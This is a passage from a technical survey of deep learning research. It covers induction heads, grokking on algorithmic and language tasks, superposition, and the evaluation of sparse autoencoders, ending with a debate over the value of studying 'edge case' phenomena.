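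This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result because the tasks differ. A sequence of artificial tokens contains its own patterns, which a head that matches and copies can exploit directly. Giving the opposite of a word that appears nowhere in the examples requires another mechanism, even if the examples show what kind of answer to give.

Induction heads appear in both two-layer models and models with billions of parameters, and in both they are important for repeated patterns and for using long contexts. The claim that they cause most in-context learning holds up in small attention-only models, under Olsson's measure. For few-shot tasks in models above a billion parameters, the best available evidence suggests that function-vector heads contribute more. The experiments that separate the effects of the two kinds of head only cover models up to 7 billion parameters.

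## Grokking: generalization long after memorization (from 2022)

Induction heads form within the first few percent of a language model's training, but some small networks learn a general rule only long after they have fitted their training data perfectly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delay *grokking*.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained transformers with two layers and about 400,000 parameters to fill in the tables of mathematical operations such as division mod 97. In arithmetic mod 97, you keep only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. The networks received each number as an unrelated symbol and had to learn the structure from the equations alone.

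The division table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. It got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. With batches of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 epochs. The validation loss rose until about step 100,000 and then fell, as in double descent over training time.

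The delay depended strongly on how much of the table the network trained on. For a different operation, combining two reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues measured how long validation accuracy took to reach 99%. When the training set was around 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% made it about five to eight times as long. Fitting the training data still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With larger shares of the table, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. The long delay appeared only near the smallest amount of data from which the network could learn the rule. The network never generalized on one of the more complicated operations within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

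### A circuit for modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113, with 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The trained network turns addition into rotation around a circle:

1. The embedding turns each input a into the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b, at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number.
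2. The attention and MLP layers combine these waves using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score built from cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies.

For the right answer, a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single cosine barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14, but −0.99 at k = 35. If all five cosines counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

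Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Keeping only the parts at the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. This is unusually complete evidence for a mechanism, and it took a lot of manual work on a very small network.

### The circuit forms before test accuracy jumps

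Once they knew the circuit, they could measure how much of it had formed at any point in training. Restricted loss is computed with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training data with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
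| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorization | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Flat | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit formed gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when the network lost its memorized answers.

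Nanda and colleagues call quantities like these progress measures. Theirs are specific to one task, and computing them requires knowing the finished circuit, so an experimenter can't use them to discover an unknown skill as it forms. They also don't predict when the jump will happen.

### Weight decay and large initial weights

Weight decay explains why the network replaces a memorized solution that already fits the training data. The circuit fits the data too, but with smaller weights. In Nanda's experiments, grokking took much longer with less weight decay and didn't happen without weight decay or some other regularization.

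Power's million-step run did generalize without weight decay, probably because other parts of training can have a similar effect. Power and colleagues used small batches and found that noise in training helps generalization, while Nanda's team computed every gradient on the full training set. Thilak and colleagues (2022) traced grokking without explicit regularization to an instability in optimizers such as Adam.

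Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay in terms of the overall size, or norm, of the weights, w. They trained networks while holding w fixed at different values. The training loss was close to zero for every w above some threshold, but the test loss was low only within a band around one value, w_c. A network that starts with weights much larger than w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and only weight decay still moves the weights. If w shrinks as e^(−γt), where γ is the weight decay, the network reaches the band after

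t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

where w₀ is the initial size. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0003, halving the weights in this way takes about 2,300 steps if γ = 1 and about 77,000 if γ = 0.03. In a small network trained to imitate another on 100 examples, the time to generalize was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data didn't depend on it. When the network started with small weights, it generalized quickly at any weight decay.

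Liu and colleagues used this to produce grokking on other kinds of data. On MNIST digits, they had to cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarge the initial weights. On film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 examples within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. The delay disappeared with standard initial weights, and the method couldn't produce one with the full set of reviews. These experiments support the explanation, but they also show that ordinary tasks grok only when training is far from normal practice.

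Arithmetic tables show the delay even at standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because the right representation matters much more for arithmetic than for other tasks. A network needs far larger weights to memorize the table as unrelated symbols than to solve it using the numbers' structure. Keeping the weights small throughout training almost eliminated the delay. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, and *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* explains the delay as the time a network takes to start learning features.

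### Small models generalize without a delay

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that models too small to memorize their training data do not grok, as expected if grokking requires memorizing first, but that being large enough to memorize the data is not sufficient. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for division mod p, for ten primes p from 97 to 139. They also trained models on random labels, which can only be memorized, and estimated that these models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so a model of about 55,000 parameters should be able to memorize them. But models somewhat larger than this still generalized with no delay.

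Song and Ye explain grokking as a race between memorization and generalization. They measured how many epochs a model took to fit random labels with the same amount of information as the training set, and how many it took to generalize on the real task. Both times fell as models grew, but memorization time fell faster. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 epochs to memorize data that fill half a model's capacity, and about 37 for data that fill a tenth. Grokking became consistent, with delayed generalization in all ten repeated runs, near the model size at which memorizing became as fast as generalizing. The correlation between the predicted and observed sizes was 0.988, although the prediction was typically 48% too high.

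Their fitted formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168 (range 149 to 193), no model of any size would grok consistently, because a bigger table takes longer to memorize and gives the network more examples of the rule. The range of model sizes that grokked consistently did shrink, but some sizes still did so at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tried grokked in every run. The result covers one family of tiny transformers, and the prediction needs recalibrating for each training setup. Still, it is evidence that increasing model size and increasing dataset size have opposite effects on grokking, and in language pretraining the two grow together.

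### Combining facts after 50 times as much training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested a skill closer to what people want from language models, combining two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, a model given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer of width 768 from scratch on all the single facts and some of the two-step combinations.

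The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, when it got at most 9.2% of unseen combinations right. It needed about 50 times as many steps to get almost all of them right. How quickly it generalized depended on the ratio of combined facts to single facts in training, not on the number of facts. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network got 96.7% of unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was almost no delay.

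Wang and colleagues traced the circuit by replacing activations and watching how the answer changed. The lower layers look up the person in the middle (Michelle), and the upper layers look up the second fact. With 7.2 combined facts per single fact, memorizing everything means storing 8.2 items per single fact, while the circuit stores each single fact at most twice. Weight decay favours the more compact solution, and increasing it made grokking faster.

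The same circuit explains why the network never learned to combine facts that appeared in no combinations during training, even after 2 million steps. Combining them would have required a second copy of those facts in its upper layers, and nothing in training led it to store one. The network did generalize to such facts on a different task, comparing the attributes of two entities.

One possible remedy is to reuse the same weights in several layers, so that one copy of a fact serves both steps. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied such a transformer and found that, on familiar kinds of examples, it followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. On this account, the long training fits memorized facts into an existing structure. The paper cautions that the resulting circuit may not extend to new facts as well as expected.

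### Why ordinary pretraining lacks the ingredients

All of these experiments make many passes over a small fixed dataset and reach near-zero training loss while test loss is still high. Language pretraining usually meets none of these conditions. In single-pass training, training and test loss stay close together, so there is no gap for later training to close.

A rough calculation suggests that large models are far from these conditions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with a loss of 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token would have to store about 58 bits per parameter to fit its data exactly. That is over 70 times the capacity Song and Ye measured, although they used tiny transformers and random labels.

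*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents grokking as a sign that more training steps could turn memorization into understanding without new data, as high-quality text runs out. This takes the small-scale result much too far. A thousand passes over the training data of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA would take about 57 years on the GPUs that made one pass in 21 days, and Power's division network needed about 100,000 passes. Long before that, repeated text loses much of its value, as Chai and Xiong found, and memorizing it can hurt the model on other text, as in Hernandez's experiments.

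Direct attempts to observe grokking in realistic settings have also failed, according to Jeffares and van der Schaar, who class it as an edge case and cite Dziri and colleagues (2024). These failures don't rule out success with longer training, but nobody has shown that a large language model that has stopped improving will start again if trained for more epochs on the same text.

### Ten checkpoints of OLMoE

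Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that a form of grokking does occur in a large model's pretraining. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that trained on most of its data about once. They took ten of its published checkpoints, equally spaced through training, and tested them on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. For each area, they used 10,000 samples of the pretraining data and a related benchmark.

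They counted a training sample as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value, and stayed there. To measure generalization, they lightly instruction-tuned each checkpoint with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and then ran the benchmarks.

Different samples settled at different times, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many had settled. Mathematics and code needed more settled samples before scores rose than the other two areas did. Li and colleagues then grouped training samples by the checkpoint at which they settled, and benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably. They matched sample groups with question groups by text similarity. In four matched pairs from mathematics, the model's answers to the benchmark questions improved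 well after the loss on the training samples had flattened, and the delay was longer for samples that settled later.

They call this local grokking because each group has its own timing. They also say that the original pattern, in which the model memorizes most of its data at once and later generalizes to most test questions at once, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

### Whether this is the same phenomenon

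"Memorized" means something much weaker here than in Power's experiments. Li and colleagues set the loss threshold separately for each area, so that 20% to 25% of the samples would pass by the end of training. In a test on the chemistry data, they varied it from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. These losses correspond to a geometric mean probability of about 22% and 14% for the correct next token, and good language models get similar losses on text they have never seen. Li and colleagues accept that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it, and that earlier work might have called this generalization. So the delay may be between two kinds of generalization, first predicting ordinary text, such as the words on a mathematics page, and later solving problems.

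Li and colleagues also formed the groups in a way that produces much of the pattern. They selected training samples whose loss stays flat after a certain checkpoint and benchmark questions whose answers stay correct after another, so a plot of these groups has to show a plateau and a jump. Only the order of the two is informative, and they concentrated on samples that settled early, which leaves more time for the jump to come later. Similar wording between the groups doesn't show that training on one caused the improvement on the other. Randomly matched groups would be a useful comparison, and removing some training data would be a stronger test.

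Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that the study has no validation split and that its instruction tuning makes it unclear whether the delays come from pretraining. Li and colleagues partly answer the objection about tuning. They trained a 55-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 25 billion tokens, tested it without any tuning, and found the same changes inside the model, though this doesn't resolve the problem with the definition of memorization.

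Muckatira's team made a split closer to the original one. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A test pair counted as exposed if its key phrase, from either sentence, appeared word for word in the training text. In five areas of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs earlier than on unexposed ones, and the other two sizes generally did too. Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long.

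This is better evidence that a model can handle familiar phrases before it can apply the rule in general. But exposed phrases are also likely to be more common, and could be easier for that reason, which a random split doesn't control for. The team had also left out areas of grammar that the models learned too quickly or never learned well, and dropped a sixth area that showed no delay. The delays were a fraction of the experiment's 2,000 steps, compared with the roughly thousandfold delay in Power's division task.

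### Progress that the loss curve doesn't show

Nanda's finding that a network can change a great deal while its loss stays flat carries over best to large models. Li and colleagues measured this in OLMoE by tracking how it routes inputs to experts. They listed the main experts each sample used and counted how many changes it would take to turn one sample's list into another's. After the loss on a group of samples had settled, this number kept falling, so similar samples came to share more of the same experts. It fell most in the early layers and rose in the last layer. By a second measure, each sample's route also became smoother from one layer to the next.

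Two checks make a trivial cause less likely. The distance between mathematics and code samples didn't fall steadily, so the model wasn't simply sending all inputs to the same experts. How evenly the model spread its work among experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

The measures correlated with benchmark scores at about 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, while the training and validation losses correlated much more weakly. But each correlation rests on at most ten checkpoints from a period when the scores were rising, and almost any quantity that drifts steadily during training would correlate strongly with the scores. The paper's supporting theorem doesn't resolve this, because it assumes fixed routing, while the experiments study routing that changes.

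Developers could still use such measurements, which need only training data and little computation. Muckatira's team suggest using them to decide when to change the mixture of training data, according to which skills have begun to generalize. A routing measure would then have to predict improvement in a new run before the benchmark scores show it, but the OLMoE study measured only how the two correlated in finished runs.

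## Superposition and sparse dictionaries (from 2022)

Nanda's team could watch a circuit form while the loss curve was flat because they knew which five frequencies to look at. In a large language model, nobody knows in advance what to look for. Single neurons are a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as being written in German, though researchers have not agreed on a definition.

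*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. The result led to three claims about large models, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that large models also do this. The second is that their features are separate units with one direction each, as the toy model assumed. The third is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, can find those directions.

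### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a vector x of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. It compresses them to m numbers and then tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and summed over inputs:

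L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When five features are always active, a network with two dimensions gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. As the features become sparser, the network represents more of them, at first in pairs that point in opposite directions. If the five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

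A short calculation shows why the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees, so their cosines are 0.31 and −0.81. Suppose all the directions have length one, b is zero, and only one feature is active, with strength x. Before the ReLU, the five outputs are

x, 0.31x, −0.81x, −0.81x, 0.31x

The ReLU removes the negative interference, leaving a squared error of 2 × (0.31x)², or about 0.19x². A network that represents only two of the five features has an error of zero for those two and x² for the other three, which averages 0.6x². Without the ReLU, the pentagon's error would be 1.5x², which is why a purely linear network gains nothing from superposition. The trained network's error is slightly lower than this calculation gives, because the network learns a small negative b that cuts off some of the remaining interference, and lengthens the directions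 to compensate.

The pentagon fails when several features are active at once. If two features 144 degrees apart both have strength x, each comes out at only 0.19x, and the inactive feature between them comes out at 0.62x. But such collisions are rare when features are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, exactly one of the five is active in 20% of inputs, and two or more in only 2.3%. At 50%, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. When each feature is active with a small probability p, the gain from representing it is proportional to p, while the error from collisions is proportional to p², so sharing space becomes more useful as features get rarer.

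In larger versions of the toy model, such as one with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Networks could also compute on features in superposition. A network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of up to 100 features, although computing them exactly takes two neurons per feature. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but thought the geometry was probably at least partly specific to the toy model.

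### From overlapping directions to a dictionary

If each activation vector h in a language model is a sum of a few directions from a long list, then recovering the list is a standard problem called sparse coding or dictionary learning. An SAE is a simple way to attempt it. It has one hidden layer, much wider than h, whose units researchers call latents:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)
ĥ = Dz + c
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

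The encoder matrix E determines how active each latent is, and each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction a latent represents. The vectors c and e are learned offsets. The first term of the loss keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The second term, weighted by λ, pushes most latents to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more latents than h has dimensions could copy h perfectly without being informative.

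The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced it with TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents for each input. They also point out that a better score doesn't always mean a better dictionary. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent by giving every possible activation its own latent, but it would have no structure.

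Much of the interest in this method came from concerns about AI safety. Elhage's team hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. A partial list would be much less useful for that purpose, so it matters whether dictionaries miss features and which ones.

### Dictionaries for larger models

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) decomposed the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Many corresponded to something recognizable, such as DNA sequences or legal text. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only 12 million ever became active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

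Templeton's team also changed the model's behaviour by setting latents by hand. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal range, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and wrote that it was the bridge. This is good causal evidence that the latent's direction is related to the bridge. It doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction as a unit, since adding any vector related to the bridge might have a similar effect.

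Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that put dead latents (ones that no longer activate) to use, which left only 7% of latents dead. As the dictionary grew, reconstruction error fell as a power law toward a nonzero floor.

How good the reconstruction looked depended on the measure. A common one compares the rise in the model's loss when its activations are replaced with their reconstruction to the rise when they are replaced with zeros. The GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss on this measure, but even a poor reconstruction scores well because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly. Gao's team preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to pretrain a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction,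 which came to about 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

They also tested the latents themselves. For 61 known properties, such as the language of a text, they compared the single latent that best predicted each property with the best single coordinate of the residual stream, and the latents did better. Removing a latent from GPT-2 affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of output tokens, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate. Raw coordinates were a weak baseline for both tests because they have no special meaning in the residual stream. The team also found that a large share of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

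### Superposition as an explanation of scaling laws

The most direct evidence that large models use superposition comes from work on scaling laws. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the toy model on features that occur with different frequencies, used weight decay to control how much superposition it developed, and measured how the loss fell as the number of dimensions m grew.

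With little superposition, the network represents the most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the loss falls with width m as m^−(α−1) for α above 1. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and its errors come from overlaps between them. When feature j is active, output i receives an error of about Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the loss. By the bound used for token directions in the section on neural collapse, the average squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least about 1/m when n is much larger than m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, almost regardless of the feature frequencies. In the toy model it did, unless the frequencies fell very steeply with rank.

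The frequency of tokens in text falls roughly as 1/i, so α is about 1, and a language model without superposition would improve only logarithmically with width. In four open model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. The published scaling law for the Chinchilla models implies an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the −1 predicted with superposition, although each is about two standard errors away from it.

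The exponent depends heavily on the floor, though, which is a constant that Liu's fit subtracts from the loss for each combination of model family and test dataset to account for uncertainty in the language itself. Kaplan's law has no floor, and its exponent of 0.076 for parameters implies only about 0.19 for width, if parameters grow with width as they did in the Chinchilla models. Larger models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have no theory of how depth affects the loss. But they argue that the losses from depth and width should be similar when the two are sensibly balanced, which would explain why the width rule fits models that grew in both.

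For the internal evidence, they treated each token as a feature and looked at the output matrix, which has one row per token. The rows were long enough for their tokens to count as represented, far outnumbered the m dimensions, and had average squared overlaps of roughly 1/m. This establishes superposition in that matrix. However, some overlap is unavoidable with so many tokens, unless the model ignores most of them, and random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement therefore doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way. It also doesn't directly test how concepts are represented in the middle layers, where most researchers apply SAEs.

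The evidence for superposition in the middle layers is indirect. Neurons in language models often respond most strongly to one thing and weakly to several others, which is what Elhage's team saw when small networks computed with features in superposition. Researchers also keep finding recognizable topics in dictionaries with millions of latents, trained on layers with thousands of dimensions. These findings make superposition in large models likely, but they don't show what the overlapping things are.

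### Whether the features are separate units

The experimenter gives the toy model five features, so the correct number is known. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, Bricken's team found that a single latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) became several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, an effect they called feature splitting.

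Splitting alone need not be a problem, since "dog" and "greyhound" can both be good concepts. But Leask and colleagues (2025) used a smaller dictionary to break down the latents of a larger one and found that some were combinations. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and other parts. They concluded that SAEs do not find a standard set of units. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with the same data and dictionary size, changing only the random starting weights, and different runs still learned different latents. If the model had one fixed list of features and SAEs reliably found it, the runs should have learned the same latents.

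Chanin and colleagues described a related fault, called absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might not activate on "lion" because a latent for lions already includes the spelling. Training encourages this because the sparsity term of the loss is lower with one active latent than with two. So the dictionary can have gaps in a concept that the model itself represents without gaps.

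Some of the activation also resists description as a sparse sum at all. The formula that Gao's team fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries includes an error that extra latents can't remove:

error floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here k is the number of active latents, and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. At k = 128 the floor is about 0.18, which implies by extrapolation that even an infinitely large dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. A larger k lowers the floor a little. The team suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. The toy model's picture of the features can still hold if the unexplained part is mostly noise, but if the model uses that part to compute, a list of directions of any length is an incomplete description.

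### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A recognizable latent might reflect something the model learned, or only a regularity in the text. To tell these apart, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Some copies kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

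They scored 100 latents from each dictionary automatically. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and then a language model used the explanation to judge whether tokens marked in other examples activated the latent. The random-noise control scored near chance. Latents from random and trained models often got similar scores, especially at the larger sizes. At 70 million parameters the random models scored noticeably lower, and Bricken's team had also found a clear gap between random and trained one-layer networks. This kind of check was therefore less informative on larger models than on the smallest ones.

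One reason may be that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum h = Fs, where s holds a few active features and F their directions, then multiplying by any matrix M gives

Mh = (MF)s

The features and their sparsity stay the same, and only the directions change. An SAE can then find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing. Heap's team tested this idea only in toy models and presented it as a possible explanation.

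In trained models, SAE latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as you would expect of more abstract features, while in random models latents mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores miss this difference. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

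In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in a toy setting where the true features are known. They generated 100-dimensional vectors, each the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200, and trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents. Most earlier tests of this kind used only about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models usually have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions.

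When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three types recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At the frequencies the team used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for roughly 50% to 60% of all feature activity, which helps explain how a dictionary can reconstruct well and still miss most features. The missing features were mostly rare ones, which would most worry anyone who wants a complete list for safety reasons.

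The features in this test were independent, while real ones tend to occur together. Korznikov's team argue that more realistic data would be harder. TopK did well when features were equally common, which shows that the method can work in principle and that its failures depend on the SAE's design and the data.

They then trained SAEs on layers of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and Llama 3 8B, keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The table gives the Gemma results, with JumpReLU SAEs in the first row and BatchTopK SAEs in the others. The number of active latents varies somewhat between rows.

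| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Predicting a known concept from one latent (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

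The soft-frozen SAE still has plenty of room to learn. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with almost any target. The soft-frozen SAE's good scores are therefore weak evidence that the tests can't detect learning. The fully frozen versions are a better control. They did clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts, so those tests do detect something that training adds. The concept test barely detected it. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

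Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves. They propose that any new type of SAE should have to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin.

### Simple baselines and circuit tracing

Researchers have also judged dictionaries by whether they help with practical tasks. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting a concept in its activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than SAEs did. The best method for detection was also simpler than an SAE, and used the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Also in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith and colleagues) tried to detect harmful intent in user requests. A linear classifier on the raw activations did better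 than one on SAE latents, particularly on kinds of request that differed from its training examples. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these baselines need someone to name the concept first and, for detection, to collect labelled examples. An SAE needs neither, so it might still find things nobody thought to look for. It is therefore reasonable to use SAEs to explore a model and form hypotheses that other experiments can test. This is a much more modest use than listing every feature, and a dictionary with gaps and arbitrary splits can still be useful for it.

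Anthropic's work on circuit tracing (2025) is the most developed example. It uses related dictionaries called transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP layer from its input through a small number of active latents, instead of reconstructing a single activation. The researchers then trace which latents influenced which others on one prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku activated latents for Texas as an intermediate step to answering "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the team replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This intervention is better evidence than an automatic explanation score because it changed a step inside the model and produced the predicted answer. The graphs include error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to capture, and the researchers found a satisfying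 explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried.

Superposition is also part of the reason researchers study models one prompt at a time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, which are connections between features that exist because of superposition. In the pentagon, for example, the entry of WᵀW for two neighbouring features is 0.31, although the features are unrelated. A researcher who reads connections straight from the weights would mistake this for a real connection. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so most such connections have no effect. Olah and colleagues consider interference weights a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits beyond single examples.

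By 2026, critics and defenders of SAEs disagreed more about what would count as finding the right features than about whether models use superposition. Korznikov's team did not run its frozen controls on transcoders and does not claim that the same gaps would appear there, so the question remains open for circuit tracing.

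## The dispute over what separates findings that carry over (2025 and 2026)

Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets have attracted far more research than their role in large training runs would suggest. Jeffares and van der Schaar searched the 2024 main-track papers at three leading machine-learning conferences for those phrases and found at least one in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. These counts include papers that mention a phrase only in passing, but they show how familiar the findings are. Jeffares and van der Schaar call all three edge cases, meaning phenomena that challenge researchers' intuitions but are not prominent in practical applications. They think explaining an edge case for its own sake may have little more value than solving a puzzle.

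### Narrow and broad explanations

They want researchers to keep studying these phenomena, but they object to narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which account for one phenomenon in one setting and predict nothing elsewhere. To show how easy it is to produce one, they rounded the parameters of some networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, mostly because of the size of the weights. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so small weights round to non-primes, and the count rises as the weights grow.

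A broad explanatory theory is about something that matters for deep learning in general. The textbook bias-variance trade-off is one, because it implies that a developer should stop enlarging a model once test error starts to rise. Double descent is useful evidence against that advice, even if nobody encounters the peak in practice. Work on grokking also had a practical by-product, since it led Prieto and colleagues (2025) to find numerical instabilities in the softmax function and develop a more stable alternative.

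Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. The first is that some research is driven only by curiosity, and they reply that most people in this field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already know all this, and they reply that many papers still explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything broader. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will be useful. They accept that such estimates are noisy, but reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one and that researchers and funders already rely on them.

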